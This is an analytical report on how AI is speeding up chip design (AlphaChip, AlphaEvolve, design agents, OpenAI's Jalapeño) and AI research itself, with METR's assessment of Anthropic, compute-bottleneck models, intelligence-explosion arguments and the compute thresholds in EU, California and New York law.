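Timing is one of the main tests of a layout. The clock on a 1.48 GHz chip ticks every 676 picoseconds, and each signal has to arrive before the next tick. Engineers add up how late all the late signals are to get the total negative slack, which should be as close to zero as possible.

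| Stage | Typical time | How engineers score the result | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Months | Simulated speed, power and area | Propose and test designs |
| Hardware description code | Months | Tests against a reference model | Write and debug code |
| Synthesis | Repeated during design | Estimated power, area and timing | Rewrite circuits, tune the software |
| Placement and routing | Months | Power, timing, wire length, broken design rules | Place macros, tune the software |
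| Verification | Months, alongside the other stages | Failed tests, untested behaviour, proofs of equivalence | Write tests and trace faults |
| Manufacture | Six to nine months on the newest processes | Share of chips that work | Speed up simulations of chip printing |

The manufacturing time is Sankaralingam's estimate. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* puts most design stages at several months each, though they overlap, and describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for an advanced AI chip. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives the usual time as two to three years.

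The survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) distinguishes AI that improves a conventional solver from agents that run a whole workflow. The best-known example of AI applied to a single step is Google's AlphaChip, which places macros.

### How AlphaChip places macros

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning and treats placement as a game in which each move puts one macro on the chip. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the steps:

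1. The software divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. For Ariane, an open-source processor, this reduces 83,000 cells to 799 clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. Ariane has 133 of them.
3. A simpler method finds positions for the clusters.
4. The software calculates the cost of the layout. The lower the cost, the higher the reward.
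5. Training adjusts the network, which then starts again with an empty chip.

With the weights Cheng and colleagues used, the cost is

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires need to run through the same space. For one of Google's own layouts of Ariane, the scaled values were 0.098, 0.511 and 0.868, which gives a cost of 0.787.

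This cost is a quick stand-in for the power, speed and area of the finished chip, which engineers can't measure accurately until they have routed the whole design. The network also receives it only after the last move, so it has to learn from a single score which of 133 moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing a lot of experience to learn.

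Pre-training on other designs is supposed to help, because the network doesn't have to learn placement from scratch each time. Google pre-trained AlphaChip for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that the pre-trained network produced a result on Ariane in six hours that a network without pre-training only came close to after 48.

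### The dispute over the 2021 results

Google's researchers published the method in *Nature* in June 2021. They wrote that in under six hours it produced floorplans "superior or comparable" to those of human experts in power, performance and area. They also reported better results than those from RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout. Simulated annealing keeps every change that helps and, early on, some that hurt, so that it doesn't get stuck.

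A 2022 study inside Google, *Stronger Baselines*, claimed that well-implemented simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it after an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support the study's conclusions. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, then tested AlphaChip on other designs and also found simulated annealing stronger. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the two studies in a critical review in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024.

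Goldie and her co-authors, who also worked on the *Nature* paper, replied that Kahng's group hadn't run the published method. The group had skipped pre-training, used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and used 8 GPUs instead of 16. It had also stopped some training runs before they converged and tested 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, whereas Google's blocks used processes below 7 nanometres. In response to Markov's review, Goldie and her co-authors pointed out that he had co-written the unpublished Google study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and published an addendum in September 2024 that upheld the paper.

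Most of those technical objections no longer apply to the updated, peer-reviewed study by Kahng's group. Cheng and colleagues started from the pre-trained network that Google had released in August 2024, doubled the suggested amount of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They increased the experience collectors to 256 but kept 8 GPUs. They cited Google's follow-up research as evidence that 8 GPUs were enough and that more collectors would save time without improving the result.

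Simulated annealing still achieved the lowest cost in six of nine test cases, and AlphaChip did in the other three. The table shows the results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor with four cores and 220 macros, on an academic 7-nanometre process.

| Method | AlphaChip's cost | Total wire | Power | Total negative slack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.908 | 8.9 metres | 1.569 watts | −1,449 nanoseconds | 58 hours |
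| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 metres | 1.547 watts | −425 nanoseconds | 10 hours |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.5 metres | 1.536 watts | −357 nanoseconds | Under 12 hours |

AlphaChip used about 25 times as much computing as simulated annealing, if one GPU counts as ten processors. A commercial placer from Cadence, a chip-design software company, took 39 minutes to produce a layout with only 6.1 metres of wire. AlphaChip had some successes elsewhere, including better timing than simulated annealing in more than half of the nine cases.

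The human expert's layout has the worst cost in the table but the best wire length, power and timing, which suggests that AlphaChip was optimising the wrong measure. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. When they compared pairs of layouts, the one with the lower cost had the better total negative slack only about 55% of the time, and the better power about 66% of the time.

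Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by noting that machine learning often works with weakly correlated proxies. They also objected that Kahng's group had left out layouts with a cost above 0.9, a limit the new test raised to 1.0. Leaving out bad layouts makes the correlation look weaker, but a search spends its final hours choosing among good layouts, so a proxy that can't rank those is a serious handicap.

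Pre-training had mixed results in tests. On three versions of Ariane, a pre-trained network took about as long to reach a good layout as an untrained one. But on a quadrupled version with 532 macros, only the pre-trained network succeeded. Even there, simulated annealing used 12% less wire than the pre-trained network and took 10 hours instead of 189.

### What Google's use of AlphaChip shows

According to Goldie and colleagues, Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the design of the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. It used seven more in its Axion processor. Marini (2025) reports in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* that Google also used AlphaChip for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs.

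The TPU team had good reason to reject poor layouts, because the chips' efficiency matters far more to Google than a research paper does. In 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing how each had been made. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also came first more often than human experts did. But software licences prevented Google from publishing a full comparison, and the commercial placers have had years to improve since.

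The two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other. Google's blocks may resemble one another closely enough for pre-training to help more than it does on public designs. Cheng and colleagues also didn't measure the best system available to Google. They wanted to test the 2021 claims, so they left out a newer version that combines AlphaChip with DREAMPlace, a conventional placement program.

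AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough for advanced commercial chips, but it hasn't been shown to be generally better than good conventional software. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results. Google hasn't published how much AlphaChip reduces a TPU's power use or increases its speed. In the public tests, the pre-trained AlphaChip's layouts used at most about 9% more power than the best alternative. Even if Google's version used that much less power instead, the gain would be modest and would apply only to the blocks it placed.

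Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says AlphaChip produces layouts in hours, while people take weeks or months. That would save designers a lot of work, but it would shorten the schedule only if layout had been delaying the rest of the chip. The human experts in Cheng and colleagues' tests needed less than a day per design, although those designs were simpler than a TPU.

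### AlphaEvolve's edit to a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve produced a much smaller and less controversial result. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that the TPU uses in matrix multiplication by rewriting the circuit's Verilog.

A circuit can carry unnecessary bits when engineers give a number more bits than it needs. For example, the product of two 8-bit whole numbers fits in 16 bits, and the sum of 256 such products fits in 24. If a circuit stored that sum in 32 bits, eight of them would always be zero. Removing them would save wires, gates and power without changing the answer. Google hasn't published the actual circuit, which may have contained a less obvious kind of waste.

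An evaluator for such an edit has to check that the new circuit always gives the same output as the old one. Random tests can miss a rare error, and testing every input can take too long. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. Engineers can instead use formal equivalence checking, in which software tries to prove that the outputs match for every input. Novikov and colleagues say the edit had to pass "robust verification methods", but don't name the methods.

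Google hasn't said how much the edit improved area, power or speed either. Design software used later in the process found the same improvement independently, so the edit may have added nothing to the finished chip. It was more useful as a test of whether TPU engineers would accept a language model's change to their code.

In a May 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said the company had built a counterintuitive circuit from AlphaEvolve into its next-generation TPUs. By then AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for TPU design. But a year after Google announced the first edit, Dean was still describing the chips with AlphaEvolve's circuit as the next generation.

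### Agents that write and check hardware code

Other agents attempt much more of the design process. Mohammed (2025), in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, used language models to write and test small processors. Each processor took about a million tokens, and an engineer guided the agent, especially during debugging.

A few months later, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described an agent that worked without an engineer. It started from a 219-word specification and produced a complete processor layout in 12 hours. The agent wrote the hardware code and the tests, corrected errors, and revised the design until signals arrived on time at 1.48 GHz. It checked its work against Spike, a program that simulates how a processor of this type should behave.

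The processor's benchmark score was about the same as a budget Intel chip's from 2011. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the language models' training data may also have included public code for similar processors. The first version of the system needed very precise specifications and had trouble reasoning about architecture and timing. The second took 80 hours to produce an accelerator for running AI models, a type of chip with fewer public examples to copy.

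Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, are harder to automate because small changes in the layout can affect the signal. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), agents took several such circuits from a specification to a checked layout. They simulated each circuit, checked the layout against the factory's rules and the intended connections, then estimated the electrical effects of the wires. The agents were not allowed to copy open-source designs, and every web visit was logged. The experiment used an open 130-nanometre process, which is far older than those used for AI chips.

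These projects show that agents can complete the whole sequence, but they don't show that the results are competitive. The best agents scored only about 25 out of 100 on a benchmark of circuits for AI accelerators (see the previous section). Better evidence about advanced chips comes from Jalapeño, an OpenAI chip for running language models. Shan, Xie and Nanos report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) that AI assistance made its matrix units 10% smaller and its vector units, which process lists of numbers, 8% smaller. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) also reports a 56% improvement to a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, but doesn't make clear whether the improvement is in power, speed or area.

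The reductions in area are useful but apply to only part of the chip. If the matrix units took up 30% of the chip's area, making them 10% smaller would free 3% of the total. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of AI, because Shan and colleagues describe the baseline for timing and power as the "initial blocks", which engineers would probably have improved somewhat without AI.

The commercial software makers Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens now sell similar agents. In *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, Downing (2026) notes that the companies' older tools still check the agents' work. This is useful because established software can reject an agent's mistakes. Synopsys planned to release its Autopilot platform, with seven specialised agents, by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026).

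Vendors' figures are little help in predicting how much better the chips will be. For example, Cadence advertises results up to 30% better from Maestro, a set of models for its own agents (Downing, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, 2026). But 30% is the maximum, and the baseline is a general-purpose AI model rather than an engineer using Cadence's existing software.

### How quickly OpenAI designed Jalapeño

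OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom, which helps other companies make custom chips, had taken the Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. ServeTheHome, reporting on a later presentation, specified that the nine months began with the first hardware code; much of the architecture work came earlier.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team and designing the chip |
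| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First hardware code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | Samples running in the laboratory |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| End of 2027 | Most of the planned production |

Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the team to tape-out. The usual two to three years also includes work on the concept, so 16 months is the fairer figure to compare with it. That is still very fast, particularly for a company's first chip, but the saving is smaller than the nine-month figure suggests.

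It is unclear how much of the saving came from AI. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, has described engineers starting hundreds of agents that run overnight, read the design software's logs, look for faults and adjust the software's settings. That could remove many delays, because a person no longer has to examine each failed run before the next one starts. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) also credits AI with letting engineers fit more computing power onto the chip on schedule.

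But OpenAI also attributed the speed to close cooperation between its hardware and software teams and to Broadcom's experience. Futurum Group points out that Broadcom had spent about a decade developing the packaging that such chips need. Tom's Hardware considered it unclear whether AI had played an extensive part. Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so the schedule doesn't show how much each cause contributed. A faster second generation would be stronger evidence of AI's contribution, although a team's second chip usually benefits from experience too.

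Much of the wait in this schedule comes after the design is finished. The nine months from the first hardware code to tape-out are only 21% of the roughly 42 months between mid-2024 and the end of 2027. If better agents had cut those nine months to three, the whole path would have taken about 36 months, or 14% less time.

Tape-out also doesn't always end the design work. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI already has a revised version of Jalapeño in the factory, with about 25% better performance per watt than the first samples. The company still has to test the new chips, check that enough of them work, build them into racks and install the racks in data centres. Google had a similar wait with Ironwood, which it unveiled in April 2025 and offered to cloud customers that November. AI can help with some of this, and AlphaEvolve made one company's simulations of chip printing several times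 faster, but that doesn't shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory.

OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip for running models rather than training them, so it won't directly speed up pretraining (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). It could free other chips for training, and it might also help with reinforcement learning, much of which consists of generating attempts at tasks.

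### Better chips and faster design

Automation can make each chip better or help companies design chips more often, and these gains accumulate differently. The quality gains from layout and circuit edits look fairly small so far, saving up to about 10% of a block's area or power. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's previous generation. Most of that advantage can't be attributed to automated circuit design, because Jalapeño also has a new architecture and newer memory. Nvidia's Rubin chips are a fairer comparison because they use the same type of memory. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per unit of power than Rubin but nearly the same number per dollar.

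Faster design could matter more than better layout over several chip generations. Suppose a company doubles its chips' performance per watt every 24 months. If automation cut that interval to 18 months with the same gain each time, performance per watt would grow 16-fold in six years instead of 8-fold. A 5% improvement from better layout would be a one-time gain unless later searches found more.

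The long manufacturing delay postpones the first benefit, but the interval between chip generations can still shrink, because a company can design one generation while a factory makes another. OpenAI was well into designing its second generation before it had deployed the first.

However, part of the gain comes from new manufacturing processes and new types of memory rather than from designers' work, and these arrive on their own schedules. If they accounted for half of each doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, and that half still took 24 months, speeding up the other half to 18 months would give about 1.50× a year. Designing chips even more often would then bring diminishing returns, because successive generations would have to use the same process and memory.

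## Whether compute for experiments holds back the software gains

Software progress can be delayed too, not just the supply of new chips from factories, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI gave a company almost unlimited research labour but its number of chips stayed fixed, the wait to run experiments could hold back every kind of software progress.

### Labour and research compute

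Research compute is the compute a company spends on experiments, as distinct from final training runs and serving users. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines it with research labour in a formula that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, four times the labour with the same compute gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times the progress. Doubling the compute as well multiplies that by 2^0.45, or about 1.37, for a total of about 2.9. The formula has no ceiling, since each doubling of labour speeds up progress by about 46% even if compute never grows.

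Labour here means useful work by people and AI together, which is hard to measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where the company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but technical staff who worked four hours for every hour that passed. Those staff would do everything faster, including meetings and thinking, so a fourfold increase in code alone is worth much less. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), considers researchers who produce eight times as much code and notes that some of it may add nothing to the research, perhaps because they wrote it for the fun of getting a model to write code. Kwa guesses that a company's research would go twice as fast with about 3.5 times the labour. Greenblatt's exponents give nearly the same answer (3.5^0.55 = 1.99), although others at METR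 disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

At the other extreme, labour and compute could be strict complements, like left and right shoes. The rate of progress would then be

rate = the lower of (research labour) and (research compute)

which has the same shape as a roofline. If the two inputs were in balance at the start, four times the labour would achieve nothing until the company bought more chips. Between the extremes is a weighted harmonic mean:

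rate = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

| Change in inputs | Greenblatt's exponents | Harmonic mean | Strict complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× labour, same compute | 2.1× | 1.7× | 1× |
| 4× labour, 2× compute | 2.9× | 2.8× | 2× |
| 1,000× labour, same compute | 45× | 2.2× | 1× |

Treating labour and compute as strict complements seems too pessimistic for small changes. A researcher with more time can catch bugs before a run starts, stop bad runs early and think harder about which experiments are worth doing. But it isn't clear that a thousand times as much thinking would keep helping, and the bottom row of the table shows how much the result depends on whether it does. Greenblatt's exponents and the harmonic mean differ by only about a quarter at four times the labour, so a forecaster could fit today's evidence with either and later be wrong by a factor of 20.

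Economists summarise the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 1 for Greenblatt's formula, 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 0 for strict complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute are substitutes. Their other model accounts for the growing size of the best AI models, which means the same compute is enough for fewer full-scale experiments. In that model, labour and compute are complements. The data doesn't settle which is right, and I wouldn't expect it to with only four companies over ten years.

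### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the current pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

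METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

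Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but the unreleased models make that explanation much harder to support. Anthropic told the public that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

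METR judges the current acceleration to be "around twice", though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of this acceleration, with other causes more important in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Yet AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

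Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks it looked for. METR also didn't publish separate figures for the stages of training.

The public evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from kernels, algorithms or data. It weakly suggests that kernels were not a large direct source. Faster kernels raise utilisation, so if METR measured training compute in FLOP performed, a large direct gain from them would have appeared as faster growth in training compute, which METR ruled out. Kernels could still have helped indirectly, by reducing the hardware time each experiment needs. That makes algorithms, data and post-training the likelier direct sources, but no public evidence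 separates their contributions.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to the labour it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. For example, if training compute grows 4.1× a year and software efficiency 10×, training compute contributes about 0.6 times as much as software on a logarithmic scale, so software would have to improve 2.6 times as fast. Cotra estimates this factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of the speedup are both uncertain.

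Software progress depends on research compute as well as labour. Cotra treats the two as equally important, which makes each exponent one half, so labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup. Speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times would therefore take 4 to 9 times the labour, compared with 3.5 to 7.4 times under Greenblatt's exponents. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because a company that works faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, which makes new ideas harder to find.

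Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, surprisingly close to Cotra's own estimate of 10, as Cotra notes. I put little weight on the match, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help, and Cotra's estimate is very uncertain. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos, Greenblatt thought even that was very unlikely. Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's result is evidence that this forecast was too low, but it doesn't show that the staff were right about their own productivity.

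### Did AI or more research compute cause the speedup?

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute stayed on its old path, but Tadepalli argues that it probably didn't. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, which makes each extra chip for experiments more valuable. A company whose labour becomes K times as productive therefore has a strong incentive to expand its research compute by a factor of K too.

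In that case progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44% for AI's labour and 36% for research compute. A twofold acceleration would then be the product of about 1.36× from AI's labour, 1.28× from research compute and 1.15× from everything else.

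If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's researchers are also less superhuman than Cotra's figures suggest. Software could improve two to three times as fast with two to three times as much labour and compute, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. A 12-fold gain would then be hard to explain.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because research compute is a separate quantity. METR also found no obvious bottlenecks over the next year, but that doesn't refute it either, because a company that can keep adding chips for experiments won't run short of them. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this second finding, so outsiders can't tell whether METR accounted for growth in research compute.

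But Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and published figures don't show that it did so. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic clearly had more chips to assign to research. However, compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier rate of progress, so only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration.

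Testing this would require figures for Anthropic's research compute in each quarter since 2024. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation, which can't show a change in trend. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

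The result also depends on the price of extra compute. A company that wants more chips for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and customers, so each addition may cost more than the last. If the cost of one more unit doubled whenever research compute doubled, Greenblatt's exponents imply that a company whose labour had quadrupled would expand its research compute by only about 1.6×. AI's labour would then account for 62% of the whole acceleration instead of 44%. AI's share passes one half if the cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling of research compute. Because chips are so scarce, a rise that large seems quite likely to me, so I wouldn't treat it as established that AI's share is below half.

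Whether METR's 80% is correct also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic expanded its research compute because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then AI caused that part of the speedup too, and the 80% could be correct as it stands. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what would happen if research compute stopped growing, which is why he draws a lesson from it for regulation.

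### Can software speed itself up on fixed chips?

How far automated research could go also depends on whether compute for experiments limits software gains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers how the software feedback loop would run if AI did all AI research and hardware stayed constant. If each round of improvement took less time than the one before, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

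Forethought expects a company at that point to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. To assess this, Forethought compares past software progress with the growth in human research effort needed to sustain it. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, an estimate that leaves out post-training. The cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months, but that figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on six months for both, which is faster than research effort grew, and concludes that progress could keep accelerating.

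The trouble with the comparison is that research compute was growing too. Suppose that in a typical year research labour doubles once, research compute doubles twice and software efficiency doubles twice. Judged by labour alone, each doubling of researchers produces two doublings of software, and the loop accelerates easily. With Greenblatt's exponents, the combined research input grew by

0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45 doublings

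so keeping up a steady pace took 0.725 doublings of input for each doubling of software. Once AI does the research on fixed chips, a doubling of software supplies twice as many AI researchers but no more chips, and input rises by only 0.55 doublings. That is too little, and each doubling of software takes about 13% longer than the last. The initial jump in labour would still make progress much faster than it is now, but the pace would then decline.

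Forethought answers that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments the same chips can run, research input doubles too. The loop then accelerates again, with each doubling of software taking about 17% less time than the last.

I think this is the main crux. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to repeat an experiment at a fixed level of capability. They don't help if an experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run, as experiments on scale-dependent gains might. Both kinds of experiment exist, and nobody knows what mix future progress will need. Faster software growth in the past would also strengthen Forethought's case. If software grew 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, rather than doubling twice a year, the loop would accelerate slightly even if experiments didn't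 come to need less compute.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wild disagreement among experts about whether limits like these would block the loop. A direct test would give similar teams the same problem and different amounts of compute. METR tried a related design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8×. The same method could hold the AI model constant and vary the number of GPUs. The pilot itself provides little evidence about research compute, because testing a short script takes little compute.

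### What scarce compute does to the order of the gains

Cheap labour lowers the cost of some ideas far more than others. Suppose developing an idea takes $1,000 of labour, and AI reduces that to $100. If the idea is for a kernel, timing it costs a few cents, so the total falls almost tenfold. If the idea is for a training algorithm, testing it in a series of four runs from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP takes about 780 hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation. At $3 an hour that is $2,300, so the total falls only from $3,300 to $2,400. The gap would be wider at a leading company, where a convincing test may need much larger runs.

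A company short of research compute should therefore direct its new labour to ideas with a high expected gain per GPU-hour. This favours work on kernels, compiler settings and scheduling rules. Post-training and data work can also offer such gains when small runs produce reliable results, as in the search that tested 200 data-selection rules for $400.

Efficient kernels also let researchers run every other kind of experiment with less chip time. If better kernels doubled the utilisation of a company's research chips, the company could run twice as many experiments, and by Greenblatt's exponents its software progress would speed up by 37%. If labour and compute were strict complements and compute was the limit, the rate of progress would double. The more research depends on compute, the more a faster kernel helps the people working on algorithms and data.

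Serving can matter even more, because it may use more chips than research does. Companies don't publish the split in enough detail, so this example assumes that serving uses 50% of a company's chips and research uses 20%. In tests by Oliaro and colleagues, agents sped up the serving of large language models by at most 6%. A 6% gain would free 2.8% of the company's chips. Moving those chips to research would expand research compute by 14% and speed up software progress by about 6%. Automated researchers run on serving software too, so the same gain would lower the cost of research labour.

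These benefits depend on how the company uses the chips it frees. If customer demand is strong, it may use them to serve more requests instead of running more experiments, and research would gain only through the extra revenue. Faster kernels could speed up experiments within weeks, but the ceiling on utilisation limits how much.

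## What each kind of gain does to training-compute thresholds

Research compute affects how fast a company improves its models, but lawmakers mostly look at training compute. The European Union, California and New York place duties on developers who train models with more than a certain number of FLOP. Automated research can bring a capable model under such a threshold or push a less capable one over it, depending on which part of the work improves.

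### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU has the lowest threshold, at 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of July 2026. The law presumes that a model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses 10^26 FLOP, and so does New York's RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts the heaviest duties on large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

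| Law | Threshold | What counts | Duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Pretraining, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other work meant to improve the model before release | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| SB 53 | 10^26 floating-point or integer operations | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
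| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Closely aligned with SB 53 | File disclosures, publish risk-management documents, report safety incidents |

The hypothetical ninety-day run on 10,000 chips, at 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above the European threshold and below the two American ones.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply the Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A developer must estimate a model's training compute before the main pretraining run, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as "general-purpose" above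 a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The model's developer must then provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests three weeks after that power took effect.

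### Why regulators start with compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, not how much arithmetic went into it. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas a developer has to plan and reserve chips before a large run and so knows roughly how many FLOP it will take. Compute also combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. For many language models,

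training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the European threshold. Developers can also calculate the total from the chips they used, as for the ninety-day run. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls such thresholds the best tool currently available for identifying models that may need closer scrutiny. On this view, a high compute count is a reason to check a model but doesn't show that it is dangerous. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, similarly describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

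### Better algorithms and data lower the count

As algorithms and data improve, a fixed threshold gradually stops catching a given capability. If a capability costs C FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it costs

C / g^t

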